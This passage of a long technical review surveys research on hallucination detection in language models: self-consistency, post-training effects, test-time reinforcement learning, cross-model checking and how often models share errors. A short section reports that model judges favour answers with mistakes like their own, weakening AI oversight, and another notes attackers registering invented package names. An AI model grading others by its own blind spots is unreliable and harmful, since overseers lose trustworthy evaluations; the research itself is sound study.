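A model may repeat a wrong answer because it learned a falsehood, like the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. It may also repeat one even when it can give the right answer in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then put each question in a different context. One version began with a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

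These changes led the models to answer some of the questions wrongly. Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers using three measures, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they set the cut-off between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters.

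When confidence was measured by token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions with a confident error in either context had one in both. In random selections of the same size from each model's errors, the overlap was only 3% to 13%. Someone who repeated a question in only one of these contexts could therefore see the same wrong answer many times, even though the model could answer correctly in another.

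A model can also get a fact wrong during long reasoning but right when asked about it separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, used a larger model to find the first false step in failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small model, and to turn the fact involved into a standalone question. Qwen3-4B answered that question correctly in more than two thirds of the failures. Only about a tenth of the failures came from facts it could not supply even then.

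### Training that narrows the spread of answers

*Post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Developers train the model on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of responses that earn high rewards. If a model spreads its probability over several dates because it lacks a fact, this training can concentrate the probability on one of them without teaching the model which is true. As with lowering the temperature, the agreement rate goes up, but the most common answer can stay the same, in which case a majority vote is no more accurate than before.

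Ding suggests this may explain GPT-4.1's high agreement, citing OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, but did not test it. Simhi and colleagues have more direct evidence because they compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. For the original Mistral 7B, about 20% of wrong answers on questions it could answer had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The Llama and Gemma models showed a similar change.

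### Rewarding the majority answer

*Test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question many times, and the training software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards only the answers that match it. The method needs no answer key, so it can train a model on the same questions the model has to answer.

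Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and other answers 10%. The wrong answer wins the vote. If training multiplies its odds by nine, the model gives it 90% of the time and the right answer only 8%. If the right answer had started at 50% instead, the same training would have raised consistency equally, but accuracy would have risen from 50% to 90%.

More samples don't correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If each answer is right with probability ρ, the chance that a majority of m samples differs from the model's more probable answer is at most

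exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This limit falls quickly as m grows, so the majority converges on the answer the model gives most often. If ρ is 0.4, the majority answer is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 2% with 101.

The researchers tested the original method on five small models and six benchmarks. Average accuracy over repeated answers rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four. In the other three, training collapsed before it finished. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training for three of the models:

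| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 0.3 → collapse | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

Two of the collapses happened on AIME 2025, where the models were almost never right initially, so most majorities must have been wrong. But initial accuracy doesn't explain every result. Llama 3.2 3B improved on MATH-500, where it started at 40.3%, and collapsed on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where it started at 43.5%. A related method called RENT, which rewards certainty itself and takes no vote, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations.

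*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a wrong majority reinforces itself. When training rewards a wrong majority answer, that answer becomes more common in the next round of samples and so even more likely to be rewarded again. Wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions, so the risk is greatest where a model most needs to improve. Once the right answer stops appearing among the samples, training can no longer reward it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this failure.

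Wang, Wang and colleagues also developed a version that makes smaller changes when the majority is narrow, since another set of samples might give a different winner. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. It can't correct a large majority for a wrong answer, because without outside information such a majority looks the same as one for a right answer. Both AIME 2025 runs that collapsed under the original method also collapsed under the new one.

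### Consistency training with an answer key

Rewarding consistency is safer when training also rewards correct final answers. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on problems with known answers, sampling eight solutions to each. A solution earned a reward if its final answer was right. The training software then compared each step with the other solutions and gave more credit to steps that those solutions supported. Solutions with the right final answer counted four times as much as the others in this comparison.

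After consistency training, the model solved 72.2% of problems correctly, up from 66.3%. Errors on facts that the model could supply when asked separately fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all problems, while errors on facts it could not supply barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.2%. This fits the theory that consistency training helps when the model can already recall the fact, because most of its solutions will then tend to get that step right.

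Most of the improvement probably came from rewarding correct answers. Across seven benchmarks, the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.8% before training, 64.3% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 66.0% after training that also included the consistency comparison. The comparison therefore added about 1.7 of the 8.2 points gained.

### Making wrong answers vary again

Training a model on its majority answers can make its remaining errors harder to detect, even when it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but it now repeats the same wrong answer every time on each of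 those 40 questions, and semantic entropy can no longer distinguish these errors from right answers.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to reverse this effect. They found that Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, then trained three models to vary their wording. One method paired each question with several phrasings of the right answer. The other, a form of *preference training*, taught the model to favour a varied list of phrasings over a repetitive one. All the phrasings had the same meaning, so neither method taught the models to give different facts.

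Semantic entropy rose anyway, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. A plausible explanation is that a model that can recall a fact will state the same fact in different words, but a model that is guessing may change its guess when its answer starts differently. With the cut-off set to pass 80% of right answers, 33.7% of hallucinations on NQ-Open went undetected before training on several phrasings, compared with 19.0% afterwards. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%.

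The effect on accuracy depended on the method. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA:

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.78 | 56% |
| Several phrasings of each answer | 0.81 | 61% |
| Preference for varied phrasings | 0.82 | 70% |

Training on several phrasings made errors easier to detect but also more common, which is a poor trade for most users. Preference training improved detection without reducing accuracy in this case. The gains were less clear elsewhere. On NQ-Open, ordinary fine-tuning raised the same model's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.75, about as much as the best new method did. Some NQ-Open questions also have several right answers, which are still a problem for semantic entropy.

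## Detecting hallucination by comparing different models

A second model can expose an error that the first repeats, because the two were built differently and may have learned different things. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models were each asked ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. Mixtral 8x7B, generally the weaker model, named Rea all ten times.

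We can measure this by scoring each pair of answers 0 if they name the same singer and 1 if they don't. Pairing each of Llama's ten answers with all ten, including itself, gives 100 pairs, of which 18 differ, so the average distance is 0.18. Pairing Llama's answers with Mixtral's also gives 100 pairs, but 90 differ, so the average distance is 0.90. Xue and colleagues measured almost the same distances, 0.18 and 0.92, using software that estimates whether one answer implies the other. Llama's answers look fairly safe when compared with each other, but very suspect when compared with Mixtral's.

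These detectors use a second model as a *checker* to test the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues' probe also used a second model, but it needed labelled training answers and that model's internal states. Most of the methods below need only the models' text.

### Early methods

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, reworded each question and also put it to a second model. Their method has four steps:

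1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any whose meaning has changed.
2. The first model and the checker answer the rewordings.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer.
4. The score is the share of comparisons in which the meanings differ, with the two models' results added together.

The third step compares questions as well as answers because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. In one example, a model repeatedly answered that 3691 is not a prime number, usually with the explanation that it was "divisible by 7 and 13". The same model correctly answered yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one.

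On a set of questions asking whether a number is prime, rewording alone raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. But every number in the set was prime and every false answer was "no", so a detector that flagged every "no" would have scored 1. Open-ended questions were a better test. With GPT-3.5 as the first model, repeating HotpotQA questions gave an AUROC of 0.74, rewording them gave 0.81, and putting the rewordings to a 33-billion-parameter checker model gave 0.88. On questions taken from real Google searches, the figures were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.73, so the checker was less useful than the first model's own answers to the rewordings.

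*CrossCheckGPT* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) extends SelfCheckGPT to several models and ranks them by how much they hallucinate. The method compares each sentence a model writes with passages from other models, and assumes that independent systems rarely invent the same thing. For ten models writing biographies, its ranking correlated at 0.82 with their average ranking on ten existing measures, compared with 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT's ranking.

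### Adding self-disagreement to the gap between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine both kinds of comparison in one score. They first measure how similar a model's answers are to each other and how similar they are to other models' answers, then calculate:

- self-disagreement = 1 − similarity among the model's own answers
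- gap = similarity among its own answers − similarity to other models' answers
- total = self-disagreement + gap

The paper calls these aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. The model's similarity to itself cancels out of the sum, so the total is 1 minus its similarity to the other models. Splitting the total shows how much comes from inconsistency among the model's own answers and how much from additional disagreement with the other models. The table uses the same scoring as the song example, with ten answers from each model.

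| Answers | Self-disagreement | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models always give the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first model always gives one answer, and the others never give it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama and Mixtral on the song | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| The first model gives ten different answers, and the others give none of them | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |

If the first model is wrong, the second row shows a self-consistent error, and only the gap reveals it. The first row's total is 0 whether the shared answer is true or false.

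Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. A program that turns each answer into a list of numbers measured the similarity. These are average AUROCs over the five models for six of the tasks:

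| Task | Self-disagreement | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The gap alone was a poor detector on several tasks, but adding it to self-disagreement improved the average on all ten. However, each task had only 100 questions, and the models got 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions right, so each CoQA score depends on three to seven wrong answers.

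The researchers also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult short questions. Using the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The improvement for GPT-4o is substantial, but 0.58 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both models are well behind current ones.

A higher AUROC can mean a fairly small gain for a user. The five open models answered about 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. If they skipped the 20% of questions with the most suspect answers, their accuracy on the rest was 66% when answers were ranked by self-disagreement and 69% when they were ranked by the total.

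Taking more samples from one model did not have the same effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, self-disagreement had an AUROC of 0.78 with five answers and 0.81 with twenty, while the total reached 0.89 with just one answer from each of the five models. We should expect this if many of the remaining errors are self-consistent.

Other measures pool the answers differently. *CoE* (2026), for example, groups answers from several models together by meaning, as semantic entropy does with answers from one model.

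### Converging when right and scattering when wrong

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the gap separates wrong answers from right ones better on datasets where models tend to get the same questions right. This is the opposite of what we might expect, since models with different strengths could catch each other's mistakes. To measure the overlap on each dataset, they took the questions that at least one of two models got right, calculated the share that both got right, and averaged this over all pairs of models. Across datasets, this overlap had a correlation of +0.72 with how well the gap worked.

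A detector that compares models' answers has to flag wrong answers without also flagging right ones. If the models succeed on different questions, a correct answer from one often conflicts with wrong answers from the others and looks suspect. Disagreement is a clearer sign of error when the models succeed on the same questions, because their right answers match, but this only helps if they give different answers when they are wrong.

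Both conditions can be seen in the earlier example of two models that are each right 70% of the time. Suppose a detector flags the first model's answer whenever the second model's answer differs. Its AUROC is then ½(1 + the share of wrong answers flagged − the share of right answers flagged), which gives:

| Chance that two wrong answers match | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
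| 0% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Two models that tend to get the same questions wrong can be a good pair to compare, provided their wrong answers differ. If their wrong answers never match, the detector flags every wrong answer and only 18% of right ones, compared with 30% of right ones when the models' errors are uncorrelated. The correlation makes detection slightly worse if wrong answers match 60% of the time, because the detector then misses 35% of the first model's errors instead of 18%.

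The evidence for the +0.72 figure is thin. It comes from about ten datasets, and two of those with the most overlap, CoQA and a German-to-English translation task, are the ones with very few wrong answers. The explanation is more convincing than the exact figure, and it also fits the summarisation task, where models succeeded on different texts and the gap was nearly useless.

### Measuring how a second model reads the answer

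The checker doesn't have to write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question together with the first model's answer and record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. If the answer has T tokens and the checker gives token t the probability pₜ, based on the question and the earlier tokens, the *cross-model perplexity* is:

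exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the checker gives to the tokens in an answer. If the checker gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.2. If the third probability is 0.01, it is 5.2. A high value means the checker would have been unlikely to write that answer, which researchers describe as *surprise*. In the paper's illustration, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that year a low probability.

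The same reading also yields *cross-model entropy*, which is the average spread of the checker's probabilities at each position in the answer:

−(1/T) Σₜ Σ p log p

The inner sum runs over every possible token at a position, so the entropy there does not depend on which token the first model chose. Suppose a year is a single token and the checker gives 98% to 1941, 1% to 1942 and 1% to 1943. If the first model answers "1942", the perplexity is 100 but the entropy is only 0.11 nats. If the checker instead spreads its probability evenly over ten different years, including 1942, the perplexity is 10 and the entropy is 2.3 nats. Perplexity is therefore better for detecting answers that the checker confidently contradicts, and entropy is better for detecting questions on which the checker is uncertain.

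Gorbett and Jana compared both measures with the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. They used seven open models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, in pairs where the checker was always at least as accurate as the first model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are the mean AUROCs:

| Test | First model's entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
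|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA without one | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The checker did not need to be much more accurate than the model it checked. The best result, 0.90, came from Qwen2.5 7B checking OLMo 3 7B, a model of the same size from another developer.

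On TriviaQA with a supporting text, by contrast, the first model's own entropy did better than cross-model perplexity in nine of 14 pairs, including all six in which both models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. When OLMo 3 7B checked Llama 3 8B, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.86 for Llama's own entropy. In four of the five pairs where cross-model perplexity did better, the first model was Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that answered only 22% of the questions correctly.

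The worst case was Qwen2.5 7B checking Mistral 7B, where cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models, which were about equally accurate, had the same gaps in their knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because cross-model entropy scored 0.77 for the same pair. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers also did badly, at 0.30, so something about the answers probably made perplexity misleading.

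Wording is one possible explanation. Perplexity rises whenever the checker would have phrased an answer differently, even if it would have given the same fact. This problem hardly arises on MMLU, where an answer is a single letter.

Having the checker write its own answer usually works better than having it read the other model's answer. Gorbett and Jana compared the two methods in pairs where the checker was more than five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked. On GSM8K, flagging answers that differed from the checker's had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for cross-model perplexity. On MMLU the two methods were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. Asking the checker directly whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.60 on the four tests.

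A model can read a finished answer much faster than it can write one, because it can process all the tokens of existing text at once but must generate new ones one at a time. This matters most when the checker is a larger model, since a user could simply take the larger model's answers if it had to answer every question. Gorbett and Jana therefore propose using a quick reading by the checker to decide which questions to pass to the stronger model. The checker's token probabilities must be available, but the answer can come from any chatbot.

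### When to consult a second model

Checking every answer can cost far more than producing it. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks a 7-billion-parameter one with the same number of samples, the checking takes about ten times as much computing as the first model's answers. Xue and colleagues therefore use the checker only when the first model's consistency is intermediate:

1. The first model answers ten times, and software measures the average distance between its answers.
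2. If the distance is below a lower cut-off, the answer passes. If it is above an upper cut-off, the answer is flagged as a hallucination.
3. If the distance is in between, the checker also answers ten times. The answer is flagged if the two models' answers are too far apart.

The researchers first estimated the best that any self-consistency method could do by training a neural network to predict errors from all the comparisons among one model's ten answers. The best existing methods already came close to that estimate, so the researchers turned to a second model. With Llama 3 70B as the checker, comparing models raised the AUROC by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on real Google searches.

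Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule trusts consistent answers, the ones for which a second model is most useful. They pooled their datasets and divided the answers into thirds by self-disagreement. Wrong answers had a clearly larger gap than right ones in the most consistent third, and also among the most consistent 5%, but the difference faded in the other two thirds. In the song example, the two-stage rule with a lower cut-off above 0.18 would have accepted "Elkie Brooks" without consulting Mixtral.

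Which answers to check depends partly on the goal. In the test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones, so someone who can check only a few answers will find more errors by checking inconsistent ones. But most of the errors were among the consistent answers, and users already have a reason to doubt the inconsistent ones. Catching most errors therefore requires checking the consistent answers too.

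Xue and colleagues' own results also support the objection. To get 95% of the possible improvement, they had to consult the checker on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset, and those questions probably included many with fairly consistent answers. Even 70% of the improvement required checking 40% to 49% of questions. Their rule could accommodate the objection if the lower cut-off were set to zero, because no answer would then go unchecked for being consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test the two-stage rule, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches.

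Using several models can take longer than using one, even when the total number of answers is the same. On one processor, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 392 seconds to get two answers per question from each of five models, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers per question from one model, because the software had to load each model in turn. With five processors in parallel, the five-model time fell to about 78 seconds.

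### Weaker checkers

When the model used as a checker is often wrong, its disagreement casts doubt on correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of Hamidieh and colleagues' five models on GSM8K, at 69%, and comparing it with the other four lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Xue and colleagues found that when a weaker model checked a stronger one, detection at first improved as they consulted the checker on more questions, then got worse.

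Weaker checkers can still be useful, as Mixtral was on the song. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved hallucination detection even for the larger Qwen2.5 32B. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that such a checker should have some influence over the score but not decide every case.

A checker may also refuse to answer, and a refusal doesn't contradict a false claim. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested their method on false claims that a US state once had a senator who attended a particular college. Asking the first model reworded versions of the question caught 97% of them. The two checkers caught only 21% and 46%, because they refused many of the questions for lack of information.

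### Several valid answers

Questions with several valid answers cause false alarms here too. This is one reason the total raised the average AUROC on TruthfulQA by only 0.02 over self-disagreement. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend their method mainly for tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the main weakness of methods that compare answers is software that misjudges whether two answers state the same fact. They trained a program to compare the fact a question asks for, and it improved the results of existing methods in 120 of 126 tests. The choice of software also mattered in Hamidieh and colleagues' work. On TriviaQA, replacing a measure of general similarity with a test of whether one answer implies the other raised the total's AUROC for all five models,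 by 0.005 to 0.07.

### Checkers that share the error

Closely related models may be more likely to give the same wrong answer, which comparison can't detect. *CrossCheckGPT* gives an example of how using related models can distort results. Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2, appeared to hallucinate less than Mistral when all the comparison models were also built on Llama 2. When they were all built on Mistral, the order was reversed. With both families included, the two models' scores were almost equal.

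Altered copies of one model are also a poor substitute for different models. Hamidieh and colleagues added random noise to a model's parameters and compared the original with the altered versions. This sometimes improved detection, but less than comparing the original with models from other developers did.

A second checker adds little independent evidence if it behaves like the first. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check academic citations, found that models that raised false alarms at similar rates also tended to get the same citations wrong. Choosing models from different developers reduces this risk, but how much depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

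## How often different models make the same mistake

Shared errors are easiest to count on multiple-choice tests, where two wrong answers either match or don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two leaderboards, public rankings that publish each model's answers to a test. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each, and the company Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. As noted earlier, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% by chance. On Helm, 97.5% of model pairs matched more often than chance, and on Hugging Face every pair did.

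Some pairs matched far more often. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which also processes images, gave the same answer as the text-only Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions both missed, as expected for closely related models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.9% of about 3,000 questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match on so many wrong answers, so these two probably have a common origin.

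### Company and accuracy

The researchers used regression to estimate which features of a pair make its wrong answers match. Their results imply roughly these rates:

| Pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Same company and architecture, average accuracy | not estimated | 54% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 74% | 45% |

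On Helm, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two strong models from rival companies were more likely to share a wrong answer than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, where many models are variants of a few open ones, a shared architecture mattered most.

The effect of accuracy on shared mistakes is hard to interpret because accurate models fail on fewer questions, and those questions are unusual. A larger share of them may have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Strong models' wrong answers could then match more often even if the models are no more alike than weak ones.

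Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another. The researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Models less accurate than this judge scored too high because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the judge had made the same error. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

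### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their raw agreement rate is a poor guide to how similar their errors are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA, that corrects for this:

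CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, it is:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. In the earlier example, where each model is right on 70% of four-option questions, the independent pair agrees on the expected 52% and has a CAPA of 0. The correlated pair agrees on 68% and has a CAPA of 0.33. An older measure, *error consistency*, treats every question both models get wrong as agreement and gives the correlated pair 0.40. CAPA is lower because the two models give different wrong answers on 40% of the questions they both miss.

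The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that models give to each option. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but answers sampled from the two models would match half the time. CAPA counts this as an observed agreement of 0.5 instead of 0.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and it also appeared within individual subjects.

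Uneven difficulty can also raise CAPA. In the earlier example of two models that are each right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, CAPA is 0 within each half of the test but 0.17 overall. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. Their check doesn't rule difficulty out, because in this example similarity doesn't rise with difficulty, yet overall CAPA is still positive.

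They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

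### Newer models on Colombian law

Most models in those two studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions.

The 87% rate at which failing models chose the same wrong option could have been calculated in two ways. If it is the average over pairs of failing models, chance would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance would give 67% for questions that two models missed and 63% for questions that three missed. The 87% is well above chance either way, but it is directly comparable with the 60% on Helm only if it is an average over pairs.

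A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The researchers attribute the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. With independent errors, a vote among models of that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so most of the potential gain from voting was lost.

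The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, right or wrong. The strongest models formed one cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that which models agree depends more on ability than on which company made them. But Claude Opus and Gemini had to agree on at least 77% of the questions because both were so accurate. Showing whether their errors are also unusually similar would require a measure such as CAPA.

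### Guessing alike

Two models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a false belief, because they may guess in similar ways. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that have no true answer. One model invented a concept, wrote a four-option question about it and named one option as correct. Another model then answered the question with the options shuffled. One question was about which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the invented "Zorban faith".

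Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families wrote 8,840 multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, and models then answered them. For half of the questions, the model that wrote the question did so directly. Answering models picked the option it had marked as correct 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For the other half, the model first wrote a paragraph about the concept and then the question. Answering models never saw the paragraph, but they picked the marked option 86% of the time.

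The options contained some clues. In most models' paragraph-based questions, the "correct" option was the longest more than half the time. But the researchers answered 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models, so the models evidently used patterns that people don't easily notice. Two models that lack the same fact may therefore choose the same wrong option. The experiment doesn't show that they would invent the same answer without a list of options.

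### Invented software packages

Code-writing models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Security researchers have studied these errors closely because an attacker can publish malware under such a name and wait for people to install it. The errors are also useful for measuring how often models make the same mistake, because a model can generate any name and a public registry shows whether the package exists.

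*We Have a Package for You!* (2024) collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist, under 205,474 different names. The researchers then took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Although models often repeated their own invented names, 81% of the names came from only one model. The researchers found this surprising because several of the models belonged to the same family and presumably had similar training data.

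In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names both had invented by the number at least one had invented. The average was 0.22. At that level of overlap, two models that invent equally many names each share about 36% of them with the other.

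All five models invented the same 104 names. These were only 4.6% of the 2,282 different names in the data, but they accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Counting each name once therefore makes shared errors look much rarer than counting every mention does. However, the models did not necessarily invent a shared name in response to the same request, so someone who put one request to two of them would see fewer matches than these figures suggest.

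Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package. In the 2024 test, only 13% of all invented names were within two characters of a real one. Shared invented names therefore seem to be closer to real ones, although the registries have also grown, which makes close matches more likely.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that when newer models invent Python module names, they tend to invent one-off names rather than shared ones. It found only 47 invented modules across five newer models, so it could easily have missed names that several models would invent in a much larger set of requests.

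### Invented citations and other written answers

Models seem less likely to share invented citations than real ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for academic references in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three databases. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

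At most 4.4% of the titles that three or more models gave were therefore invented. The true share is probably lower, because Naser counted a citation as hallucinated even if it nearly matched a real work. In an automated web check of 75 near matches, 71 were real.

Two models may be more likely to invent the same package name than the same paper title, because package names are short and follow common naming habits. Paper titles are longer, so invented ones can differ in many more ways. A model asked for references can also choose among many real works, and the works that several models choose are probably well known.

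Some wrong answers recur even when many are possible. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models tried to solve Dutch puzzles by finding one word that fits three clues. They gave 18,866 different wrong answers, at least 532 of which came up six or more times across the experiments. Some of this repetition may come from one model giving the same answer several times.

Numerical answers can share an error without matching exactly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, two models' average errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. If one model's estimate was far too high, the other's usually was too. A detector that checks only whether answers differ would flag these estimates even when both are wrong in the same direction. Averaging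 them would leave most of the error.

### Why the rates differ

The 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found looks inconsistent with rates of 42% to 87%, but these percentages measure different things:

| Source | Type of answer | Shared | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
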